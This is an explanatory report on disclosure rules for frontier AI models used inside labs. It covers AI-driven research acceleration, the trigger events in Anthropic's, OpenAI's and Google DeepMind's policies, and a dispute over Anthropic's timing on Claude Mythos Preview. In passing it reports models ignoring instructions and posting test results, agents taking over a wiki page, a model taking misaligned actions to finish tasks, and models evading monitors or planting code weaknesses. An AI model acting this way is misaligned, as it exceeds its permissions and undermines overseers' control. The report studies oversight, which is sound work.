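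Cunningham and colleagues try to work out when such help would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no staff or computing power. A better model helps researchers find better algorithms, and these make the next model better. The strength of this loop depends on three elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if their product exceeds one:

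return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The economists set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with the computing power used in training. There is almost no direct evidence about the effect of capability on research effort, which would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

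The economists' rough and generous calculation puts the productivity gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no conclusive benefit from AI in engineering. If staff have since become four times as productive, as in the Mythos Preview poll, each point was worth about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive. The economists consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, so each point was probably worth less than 9% over this period. They add that research output should rise less than individual productivity, because research also depends on computing power.

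By this calculation AI progress was not yet feeding on itself, but the result is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a newer estimate, by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, of a tenfold gain each year. If the newer estimate is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 (log 10 / log 3) and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The generous figure of 9% would then be above the threshold, though the true value might not be. The threshold could also be higher than 15%, because the return to research is below 1 if coding agents have made research inputs grow much faster without a matching rise in algorithmic progress.

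The 9% is also probably out of date, since the economists believe that the value of each point is rising. The twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in METR's autumn review is three times the figure from March. At Mowshowitz's rate of about 1.5 index points a month, the index would have risen roughly 10.5 points in the seven months between, so a threefold gain works out to about 11% per point. This check is rough, because both productivity figures come from staff opinion and the polls used different methods. Taken at face value, it supports the view that the loop is strengthening and puts the value of a point between the two possible thresholds.

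Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can quickly check the result, such as in making existing code run faster. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. They call a burst of progress that ends this way a growth spurt. Shortages of data or computing power could also end an acceleration, and some better algorithms may help only in larger training runs. Two of the economists write in a METR research note (2026), which does not represent METR's official view, that the evidence for any one of these obstacles is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

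Critics of internal use can make their case even if acceleration is not self-sustaining in this strict sense. If AI helped a company double its pace of progress while it kept adding staff and chips, society would still have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate is close to a doubling, although it does not isolate AI's contribution. Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its own threshold is further evidence of such a speedup. The evidence for substantial acceleration is therefore much stronger than when Stix and colleagues wrote, but the evidence for their scenario of an explosion that needs no more hardware is still weak.

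### When the developer knows and when the public knows

Not all findings come at release. OpenAI published its finding on the three GPT-5.6 models with a limited preview, before making them widely available. It concluded that none of them reached its High level for AI self-improvement, and repeated this in the system card for the full release. On August 7, the company announced that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack skills, and it confirmed this 25 days later. Anthropic assessed Model 2 without releasing it.

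A developer may also reach a judgment long before it publishes one. The critics' third premise could mean that the company does not know what its model can do while staff are using it, or that the company knows and the public does not. Early internal assessments weaken the first of these claims. Astra shows that a company can notice a dangerous capability and act on it before its formal finding is ready.

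Some ignorance of what a new model can do is probably unavoidable at the start. Stix and colleagues suspect that companies learn much about their models by using them, and Anthropic supports this view by relying on evidence from everyday use when it judged Mythos 5. The company could not have had that evidence on the first day. For the first days or weeks, it relies on quick tests and on what it knows about the previous model.

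Early assessment does not answer the charge of secrecy. If a company judges in its second week that a model is close to the threshold and publishes in its seventh, outsiders lose five weeks in which they could have prepared or objected. Companies have also been slow to disclose other things they knew about internal models. Transformer reports that OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to reveal that an unreleased model had ignored instructions and posted its test results publicly, and that it celebrated the same model's achievements in mathematics in the meantime. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also failed to disclose that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page. These were incidents rather than capability findings, but they show that a company can know something important long before the public does.

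METR concedes in a footnote that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after something they haven't heard of. It compares disclosure to the handling of a newly discovered software flaw, which security researchers do not announce to everyone at once. Thieves learn little from an announcement that a model falls well short of the threshold. But if a model can greatly speed up AI research, which is the finding the public most needs to hear, announcing it also lets thieves and rivals know that the model is worth stealing. One proposed way around this is to inform governments or outside evaluators in confidence.

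An early finding may also be wrong, or may not hold for later snapshots of the model. Mistakenly reporting that there is no danger could be worse than reporting nothing, because people might relax. A false alarm could lead rivals to move faster. OpenAI reduced this problem with Astra by calling its August assessment preliminary, which gave the public a useful warning without requiring the company to be certain.

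### Which safeguards depend on the finding

Developers choose different safeguards at different times, and only some of those safeguards depend on the content of a published finding. If every safeguard had to wait for a finding to be published, internal use would be largely unprotected.

The safeguards that a developer adds for customers, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, depend most clearly on its assessment of a model's capabilities. OpenAI matched these safeguards to each GPT-5.6 model's capabilities. For the versions it released in August, it states that it chose the safeguards based on its assessment, which again put the models below High for AI self-improvement. A finding at release is early enough for these safeguards because customers get access at the same time.

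Strong protection against theft has to be in place much earlier, by the time training ends. METR explains that a company can end misuse by taking a model offline, but someone can steal a trained model even if nobody is using it. A developer does not need a precise finding to guard against theft, since it can protect all its most advanced models as though they were dangerous. Nor does it need one to limit which employees can use a model or to monitor what the model's agents do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its research environments and extended its monitoring because of what its models had done, without waiting to classify them.

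Some internal restrictions do depend on a judgment about capability, but a preliminary one can be enough. On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to research environments with higher security because of the early evidence about its hacking skills, before the company had settled on a classification and before customers had access. This contradicts the fourth premise for Astra, but only for cyberattack skills. OpenAI has not published a comparable case in which early signs of AI research ability led it to restrict a model.

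The premise is strongest where the right response would be to slow down the research. A company is unlikely to give up a valuable research tool without good evidence that the tool is speeding up progress too much, and it will keep using the tool while it gathers that evidence. The company can later stop using the model, but it will keep the algorithms the model helped discover and the successor the model helped train. Monitoring and security do not fix this, because they would still allow a well-behaved model to speed up research as much as before.

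An earlier finding would not necessarily help either, as OpenAI's experience in August shows. In the week after it restricted Astra, the computing power devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose share of the processors rose by 17.2% in relative terms, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The preceding weeks were an unusual baseline, because most of the Astra-class runs then were tests of new safety measures. Computing power is also a poor measure of progress if researchers have to work with weaker models.

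Still, the shift makes an early false alarm less harmful, since a company that restricts a model by mistake can put most of the computing power to other use. But it also means that restricting only one model may do little to slow a company's research, however early the finding about that model comes. To slow the research, a company would have to limit computing power or automation across all its models. The relevant finding would then be about the company's overall pace, like the one Anthropic announced in November.

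## Events that can trigger a finding

Five kinds of event can require a developer to make a finding: the model's release, the start of internal use, a point in training, a calendar date, and the developer's own judgment that risk has risen. Whether the finding comes early enough to matter depends on which event triggers it. Some of these events require the developer to publish a finding, while others require it only to test or review the model, and it may keep the result private.

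The table sorts the voluntary policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on this basis. Laws add deadlines of their own.

| Event | Developer must publish | Developer must test or review, but need not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Release | OpenAI; Anthropic, if the model is significantly more capable | Google DeepMind, once a model reaches one of its levels |
| Start of internal use | None | OpenAI, for significant agents; Google DeepMind, for large-scale use of models at its AI research levels |
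| Point in training | None | OpenAI, if it expects severe risk before release |
| Date in the calendar | Anthropic, every three to six months | None at a fixed interval |
| Developer's judgment | Anthropic, within 30 days | OpenAI, if its Safety Advisory Group asks for deeper tests |

None of the three policies requires a developer to publish a finding just because its staff have started using a model, although critics of internal use worry most about that moment.

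### Release

A release is hard to hide because customers can see that a new model is on sale and ask for the findings. By then, the developer has also been able to test the version it is selling. OpenAI promises to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". Its Preparedness Framework words the commitment slightly differently, promising publication "for major deployments" without defining "major". Under the framework, OpenAI must describe the tests, their results and its reasons for deploying the model, but may shorten or redact this information to protect intellectual property or safety.

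Anthropic must publish an analysis of a model when it publicly deploys one that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed. Because the comparison is with analyzed models, a series of small upgrades can together require an analysis. Suppose that "significantly" meant five points on a capability index (the policy gives no number) and that Anthropic publicly deployed three models without analyzing them, each two points better than the one before. The third would be six points above the last model Anthropic had analyzed, so Anthropic would have to publish an analysis even though no single upgrade reached five points.

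If a finding is required only when a model is released, it doesn't cover models that stay inside the company or the versions that staff used before the final one. A developer can also delay the finding by postponing the release, or by arguing that limited access for partners doesn't count as a release.

### The start of internal use

A duty that began with internal use would produce a much earlier finding. OpenAI's framework partly imposes such a duty. It requires tests before deployment, and its examples of deployments that need them include "any agentic system (including significant agents deployed only internally)" that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". Staff run automated tests on such an agent and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group. Employees may ask for a summary of the results, but the framework gives outsiders no such right. OpenAI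 can therefore make a finding about an internal agent before anyone uses it, without ever publishing the finding.

People could also disagree about what counts as a "significant" agent or a "substantial" increase under this duty. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. A model that improves in small steps might enter wide use without any one step seeming substantial, although the framework covers minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain.

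Even a positive finding would change less for AI research than for cybersecurity. A model at OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the text, reads the rule the same way but adds "probably". For a model at the High level for AI self-improvement, the corresponding entry lists only security controls and no explicit safeguard for internal use, although the danger of this capability comes mainly from internal use. Elsewhere, the framework suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or above, as a response to models that can act alone for long periods.

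According to The Free Press Journal, much of the framework dates to 2023, and OpenAI's models are approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in it. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August but does not appear to have published it by late November, which leaves the April 2025 text in force. In that text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity before the update, and OpenAI was still applying the old framework when it announced this on September 1.

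The safety review that OpenAI now requires before internal deployment is broader than the April 2025 rule because it applies whether or not a model is a "significant agent". It is also less formal about who decides. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group's involvement seems optional. Outsiders won't know that a model has passed the review unless OpenAI publishes the result.

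OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. This provision could apply to an internal model that evaded its monitors, but not to one that doubled the pace of research without circumventing oversight.

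Google DeepMind ties a duty more directly to internal use. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework extended safety case reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that have reached its AI research levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The duty applies only after the company concludes that a model has reached one of these levels. It also doesn't cover small deployments, so a pilot in a few teams can grow for some time before anyone calls it large. As with OpenAI's safety review, the company need not publish the outcome.

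A finding at the start of internal use has to rely on tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the lessons to build new evaluations. These were failures of behavior, but tests can also underestimate capability. A developer that had to publish a finding on the first day would therefore have reason to publish again a few weeks later.

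### Points in training

A developer can also tie findings to the training process, before the model is finished. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for gains in algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements from later stages of training. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept this rule, since it revised only a point about security. Anthropic still described the policy then as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It replaced this approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version has no trigger based on training or computing power.

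A compute trigger makes assessments more frequent when progress speeds up, which a fixed schedule does not. This is a considerable advantage when the risk is faster progress itself. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, so a fourfold increase takes log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, and the same increase takes just under four months.

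But effective compute is hard to estimate, and the developer makes the estimate, so a developer that wanted more time could choose a lower one. Anthropic's first policy also called for a buffer, meaning tests that could show a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, Anthropic conceded that it had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict this confidently. A compute trigger can also miss gains that come after training, such as those from better software tools or from letting a model work longer on each problem.

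In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

OpenAI's current framework refers to training in more cautious terms. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before its release, the company will apply the framework to "an appropriate checkpoint during development", which it chooses itself. This can catch a dangerous model before staff use it, but only if the forecast is right.

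OpenAI has since moved toward a firmer rule. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites rapid progress in the company's internal research as one reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working toward full safety cases and drafting the framework that would codify the practice. Such documentation addresses whether a training run is safe to continue, and it would serve as a finding on AI research only if OpenAI also had to state how much the model speeds up its research.

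### Dates in the calendar

Anthropic must publish Risk Reports on a schedule, even if it releases no new models. Each report must cover all models that are publicly available on the coverage date. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of the models in an earlier Risk Report. Anthropic can choose to include other models.

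The policy leaves Anthropic no discretion in one case, which is that it must include any internal model it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This condition depends on how the company uses a model, which is easier to establish than how much risk the model poses. But the policy does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous", and a project might not count if a person approved the agents' plans once a week. METR found in the autumn that people still controlled Anthropic's research, so this condition probably did not yet apply to the models METR examined.

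If Anthropic started using such a model between Risk Reports, it also has to explain in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given later information. Staff who approve internal use therefore know they may have to defend the decision in public, although the explanation comes too late to change it.

Calendar deadlines are simple to check. Anthropic's first policy required it to evaluate its models every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. It used the extra days to get better results out of its tests, and then lengthened the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the coverage date for a similar reason, so that Risk Reports would no longer have to include very recent developments at short notice.

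Both changes gave Anthropic more time to work carefully and allowed the evidence to be older. Three extra days did no obvious harm, but six months is more concerning for a company that released three versions of Mythos between June and November. Reports triggered by the calendar miss any model that the developer starts and stops using between two reports. The developer can also delay a finding without breaking the rule by waiting the full six months and setting the coverage date as early as the policy allows.

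OpenAI has no comparable deadline. Its framework mentions "periodic deeper dives" to check that the automated tests still work, but does not specify how often.

### The developer's own judgment

Midway through a reporting period, with no release planned, a model may turn out to be far more useful for research than its tests suggested. Neither a release date nor a calendar deadline would trigger a report at that point. Anthropic's policy covers this case with its second kind of update on individual models. Anthropic must publish an analysis "within 30 days of determining" that it has an internally deployed model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analyzed.

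The 30 days run from the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making one. A company that had doubts about a model could go on testing it for months without starting the 30 days. It could do this in good faith, since careful staff may want more evidence before deciding. Anthropic decides whether the risks "significantly exceed" earlier ones, even for the early Model 3 that METR found stronger at AI research than Mythos 5.2.

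The 2024 policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, which it could not do if staff were undecided. The 30-day rule favors the company in that situation, because it has no duty to publish while the question is undecided.

Some of Anthropic's internal controls make deliberate stalling riskier. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and at least one recipient of these reports must be an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. This review doesn't assess the substance of the company's decisions, so it could establish that Anthropic published within 30 days of a determination, but probably not that Anthropic should have made the determination two months earlier.

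It is unclear whether the 30-day rule applies to Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its AI research threshold, because the rule refers to "an internally deployed model" and that conclusion was about the company as a whole. If the rule applies, Anthropic must publish an analysis by December 10 at the latest, 30 days after the amended prospectus. If it does not, Anthropic must still discuss whether it has crossed the threshold in its next Risk Report, which could come out as late as February.

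Under its framework, OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper tests. OpenAI's governance framework says the company has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That practice removes much of the incentive to wait for certainty, but neither the rule nor the practice sets a date for telling the public. OpenAI announced its preliminary assessment of Astra in August, although the framework does not appear to require an announcement before release.

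### Seven months under Anthropic's rule

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on August 14 with a coverage date of July 15, using the full 30 days that the policy allows. In a hypothetical worst case, staff would have begun using a new and much stronger model on July 16, the day after the coverage date.

1. The August report can leave the model out, because nobody was using it on July 15. From first use to the report's publication is 29 days.
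2. The next report is due three to six months after August 14, so by February 14, 2027 at the latest. This adds up to 184 days.
3. If Anthropic makes no determination about the model until that report, outsiders first read about it 29 + 184 = 213 days after its first use, which is two days short of seven months.

The wait is shorter if Anthropic makes a determination earlier or publishes the next report sooner.

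| What Anthropic does | Latest publication | Days after first use |
|---|---|---|
| Determines on August 1 that the risks significantly exceed earlier ones | August 31, 2026 | 46 |
| Determines the same on October 1 | October 31, 2026 | 107 |
| Makes no determination before the next report, which comes after three months | November 14, 2026 | 121 |
| Makes no determination before the next report, which comes after six months | February 14, 2027 | 213 |
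| Determines that the risks do not significantly exceed earlier ones | No deadline | No limit |

The last row matters because the wait can be longer than seven months. If Anthropic decides that an internal model adds little risk, it never has to publish that conclusion, unless it uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Outsiders then cannot tell whether Anthropic judged the risk to be low or made no judgment. One defense of the rule is that a company produces many experimental models, and reporting on all of them would bury the important reports. But outsiders would most want to check the negative judgments, because without a publication deadline a mistake could go unnoticed.

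A model can also fall outside a report's scope if it is replaced before the coverage date. If the February report had a coverage date of January 15, 2027, staff could use a model from July 16 until January 14 and then switch to a successor, so the old model would not be in use on either coverage date. On a literal reading, the report would not have to cover it. The duty to look back at earlier decisions might not help, because it applies to models that were in scope for the report. Anthropic could reasonably interpret its policy more broadly. If the successor were stronger, a report on it would also reveal most of what outsiders needed to know.

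The longest permitted wait, seven months, is a long time at the current pace of development. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in 216 days, with two other versions in between. At the ordinary rate in Anthropic's example, effective compute grows about 3.6-fold in seven months (9^(7/12)). At double that rate, it grows 13-fold (81^(7/12)), more than the 9-fold growth of an ordinary year. The wait therefore covers the most progress when AI is accelerating research, which is when outsiders most need the finding.

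Anthropic is not known to have left a model unreported for this long. It covered Model 2 in a Risk Report without planning to release it, and its frequent releases have brought frequent system cards. But the policy would permit such a delay if the company became slower or more secretive. A deadline for the determination would mostly fix this. For example, if Anthropic had to decide within 30 days of first use whether a model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier models, and then publish within another 30 days, it would report on a model that does exceed them within 60 days of first use. Staff would have less time to learn from everyday use, and some judgments would be rushed, as Anthropic found when it tested its models every three months. It could correct a rushed judgment in the next Risk Report.

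## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the day staff first received Claude Mythos Preview. Besides regular Risk Reports, the policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of an individual model's risks in two situations:

- "When we publicly deploy a model that we determine is significantly more capable" than any model in the latest Risk Report.
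- "Within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" that falls within the scope of Risk Reports.

An internal model was in scope if Anthropic determined it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". A footnote limited this to risks arising from the policy's capability thresholds, which covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The discussion had to explain how the model changed the analysis in the latest Risk Report. Since that analysis included automated research, either duty could have required Anthropic to make a finding on it earlier.

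Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on April 7, 42 days after internal use began. That month, critics compared the policy with Anthropic's own documents and argued that the discussion was late. They thought Anthropic had probably breached the first duty, because partners had received the model weeks earlier, but were unsure whether it had breached the second. They worried that a company that can't keep to a simple checklist will do worse when it faces harder decisions under more time pressure, though they did not claim that the delay had made a catastrophe more likely.

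### Whether partner access was public deployment

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its program for giving partners access to Mythos Preview, on April 7. The announcement mentioned a group of launch partners and about 40 additional organizations. It also included testimonials from launch partners, who must have tried the model beforehand. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, states that staff used the model first and that "a small set of external customers" then received it through a limited research program. The critics inferred that launch partners had used the model for weeks. This is plausible, but Anthropic does not appear to have published when they got access.

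The first duty had no grace period. If launch partners got the model on, say, March 17, and their access counted as public deployment, Anthropic published its discussion three weeks late. Whether that access counted depends on the meaning of "publicly", which the policy does not define.

The critics thought the natural place to draw the line was between use inside the company and any use outside it. If the line were drawn elsewhere, the policy would have had rules for internal models and for generally available ones, but none designed for a model that a few dozen outside organizations could use. They also pointed out that the launch partners maintain software that much of the internet depends on. If the model was misaligned, it would have had more opportunity to do damage there than almost anywhere else outside Anthropic.

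In ordinary English, however, a public deployment is one that members of the public can use. A defender of Anthropic preferred this reading, and the company's approach to assessing risk gives it some support. The *Alignment Risk Update* leaves out the risks from external use because Anthropic judged that withholding general access had greatly lowered them. On this reading, Anthropic had not publicly deployed Mythos Preview even on April 7, so the first duty did not apply.

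Anthropic's system card weakens that defense. Anthropic quoted the first duty in the card, so it apparently believed that the duty applied to the April 7 launch. The defender guessed that the quotation might have come from an earlier card, or that someone wrote it when Anthropic still planned a general release.

Anthropic had another reason to publish. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded that model's capabilities, as Anthropic recalled on its policy page in February. This promise could explain the *Alignment Risk Update* even if Mythos Preview was never publicly deployed. But it would not explain why the card quotes the first duty, and Anthropic describes the update as part of implementing version 3 of the policy.

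Anthropic could instead argue that the April 7 launch was a public deployment and the launch partners' earlier access was a private trial. The critics considered this the strongest defense but saw no principle behind it. Forty more organizations are not the general public either, and if any of them had access before April 7, the defense fails even if the distinction is accepted. "Publicly" could also mean "openly", in which case a deployment becomes public when the company announces it. That reading would fit the dates, but it would let a developer postpone the duty by not disclosing who has the model.

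The charge is therefore plausible but unproven. One critic argued that ambiguity in the policy should be interpreted against Anthropic, much as courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Employees could also have raised the question internally, through a process Anthropic introduced in February for asking informally about possible breaches. If someone used it to ask about the launch partners, the public would not necessarily find out. Even after confirming a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic "may" give public notice but does not have to.

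For AI research, partner access matters less than this dispute might suggest, because most of the acceleration comes from the developer's own use of a model. The second duty was better suited to the risk from internal use. Anthropic would also struggle to avoid both duties with the same argument. If Mythos Preview was not a public model, it was still deployed internally, and the question is then whether and when the 30-day period began.

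### When the 30 days began

The 30 days ran from when Anthropic determined that a model was in scope, and the company has not disclosed whether or when it did so for Mythos Preview. The critics worked out what each possible date would imply. The table follows their method, which counts the day of the determination as day 1.

| Date of determination | Last day to publish | Publication on April 7 |
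|---|---|---|
| February 24 | March 25 | 13 days late |
| March 8 | April 6 | One day late |
| March 9 | April 7 | On time |
| None before April 7 | No deadline yet | On time |

Anthropic breached the second duty only if it made the determination between February 24 and March 8, the first 13 days of internal use. If the count starts on the following day instead, a determination on March 8 would also have been in time.

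Like the current policy, version 3.0 set no deadline for making the determination, so Anthropic could have avoided a breach by leaving the question open for two weeks. An outsider who knew the dates of first use and publication therefore couldn't show that Anthropic had broken the rule. The critics hoped Anthropic would decide before it gave staff a new model, because the sabotage threshold was largely about what a model might do inside the company.

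Some evidence points to an early determination and some to a late one. Anthropic's system card mentions very significant progress in capabilities during training, so the company knew before February 24 that the model was unusually strong. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviors emerged only after the initial 24-hour review, while Anthropic was monitoring internal use. A company could reasonably have judged in late February that the model was much more capable, and only in mid-March that it posed more risk.

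Discovering such behavior late does not fully justify a late determination, because the policy covered internal models that "could pose" significant added risk. Anthropic did not have to see the model misbehave to decide that it met this standard. The policy required "a discussion" within 30 days, not a system card of several hundred pages, so the company could have written a short one and expanded it later.

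This part of the dispute concerns at most 13 days. If AI was making research 1.5 times as fast, that period would include a modest 6.5 extra days of progress.

### Whether a "very low" risk can be significant

Even with a determination on the first day, the 30-day period would have started only if Mythos Preview could pose "significant" risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" but did not explain how this rating related to the second duty.

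If "significant" describes the size of the risk itself, a very low risk does not qualify, and Anthropic had no duty to publish within 30 days. If it describes the increase over public models, a very low risk could qualify. Anthropic gave no numbers, but as a hypothetical example, a risk that rose from one chance in 100,000 to one in 10,000 would be ten times higher and still very low. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the sabotage risk from its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible". Because both ratings use the words "very low", they do not show how much the risk had grown.

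The policy's wording slightly favors the second reading. The words "above and beyond" imply a comparison. Elsewhere in version 3.0, Anthropic writes "significant risks in absolute terms" when it means the size of the risk itself. But that passage contrasts Anthropic's risks with those of other developers, so it is weak evidence about how the company compares its own models.

Several of Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview suggest that the increase was large. Anthropic considered the capability gap between this model and Opus 4.6 larger than the gap between previous releases. Staff used the model more autonomously than any earlier one, and it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic analyzed, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code. Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not think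 these errors were dangerous at the model's level of capability, but concluded that it had to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low.

One sentence in the update supports the opposite view. Anthropic had observed that Mythos Preview sometimes took misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but it did not believe this tendency implied "a significantly elevated risk of significantly harmful actions" caused by misalignment. This is the closest Anthropic came to denying that the added risk was significant, though the sentence covers only this tendency.

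It is also unclear whether "could pose" refers to risk before or after safeguards. Anthropic's rating of "very low" already takes its monitoring and security into account. A model that poses very little risk with these protections might pose considerable risk without them. If the policy refers to risk before safeguards, the rating does not establish whether the model "could pose" such a risk.

The footnote limiting the duty to risks "arising from the capability thresholds" allows another defense, because on a strict reading only a model close to or beyond a threshold could pose such risks. But a model that crossed a threshold would call for much stronger measures, so this reading would leave the 30-day duty with little purpose. The critics put the whole question to Claude Opus 4.6, and its response argued that there was a strong case for treating Mythos Preview as in scope. They found the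 argument overconfident and called the matter unclear. Anthropic has a better case on this charge than on partner access, because proving a breach would require both a reading of "significant" that favors the critics and a determination date that nobody outside the company knows.

### Whether the February Risk Report should have covered the model

Commenters also asked why Mythos Preview was missing from Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy. Anthropic appears to have published that report with version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, the day staff received the model.

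In the February report, Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 its most capable model and the one its staff used most, and says it considered all its models, "including those we run only internally". A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic's staff had no stronger model. By the end of the day they had one, although Opus 4.6 was probably still the most used.

The order of events on February 24 is unknown. If Anthropic published the report before staff received the model, there was no internal use to cover. If staff received the model first, the report had to cover it only if Anthropic had already determined that the model could pose significant added risk. A breach on this point is therefore harder to establish than either of the main charges.

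Some commenters wondered whether Anthropic had timed the model's internal release to keep it out of the report, or had waited for the new policy to replace the old one. Another replied that a company trying to keep the model out would have waited until February 25 to remove all doubt about the order. Nobody produced evidence of Anthropic's motive.

The policy did allow Anthropic to include additional models. If the February report had included a sentence saying that a stronger model was entering internal use, outsiders would have learned of the model 42 days sooner, even without a finding on its capabilities.

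### What Anthropic changed afterward

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to these charges. It has since revised the wording several times without saying the dispute was the reason.

The first revision, version 3.1, took effect on April 2, before the criticism and five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept both timing duties word for word but changed the test for internal models. The old test was whether a model posed significant risks beyond those of public models, and the new one was whether it posed significant risks beyond those of models in an earlier Risk Report. On its policy page, Anthropic described two other changes as minor and otherwise mentioned only "smaller edits for style and clarity."

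The critics suggested that the new comparison might have excluded Mythos Preview because there was no earlier Risk Report to compare it with. But the February report covered Opus 4.6, also a public model, and the comparison would have been much the same under either version. In any case, version 3.1 arrived eight days after the March 25 deadline that a determination on the first day would have set.

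According to Anthropic's log, version 3.3, from May 26, "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", which are publications about individual models between Risk Reports. The current wording of the two duties probably dates from that version, because the log entry for version 3.4 includes no further change to them. The table shows how the answers to the disputed questions changed between February and July.

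| Question | Version 3.0, February 24 | Version 3.1, April 2 | Version 3.4, July 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is an internal model compared with under the 30-day duty? | Public models | Models in an earlier Risk Report | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed |
| What must be significant? | Unclear: the risk or the increase | Unclear: the risk or the increase | The increase |
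| Which risks from internal models count? | Those arising from any of the thresholds | Those arising from any of the thresholds | Misalignment and automated research |
| On what date does a Risk Report's coverage end? | Publication | Publication | Up to 30 days before publication |
| Does partner access count as public deployment? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| When must Anthropic make its determination? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

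The July wording settles the dispute over "significant" in the critics' favor. The test is now whether a model's risks "significantly exceed" those of earlier models, so Anthropic can't avoid the duty merely because the risk is very low. It could still argue that the increase was too small, since the policy doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as significant. The new wording also makes clear that an analysis in a system card or another public document counts as a basis for comparison. Under version 3.1, it was unclear whether the *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview counted as a Risk Report for that purpose.

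The revision favors Anthropic on the February report. Under the current rule, the company could have chosen February 23 as the coverage date and left out a model that staff received the next day. In that case, the order of events on the day of publication would not have mattered.

The two main charges depended on what "publicly deploy" meant and when a determination was due, but Anthropic left the term undefined and set no deadline. If the company gave a future model to partners two months before announcing it, people could again dispute whether its analysis was due at the start of those two months or at the end.

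## Checks that developers make before internal use

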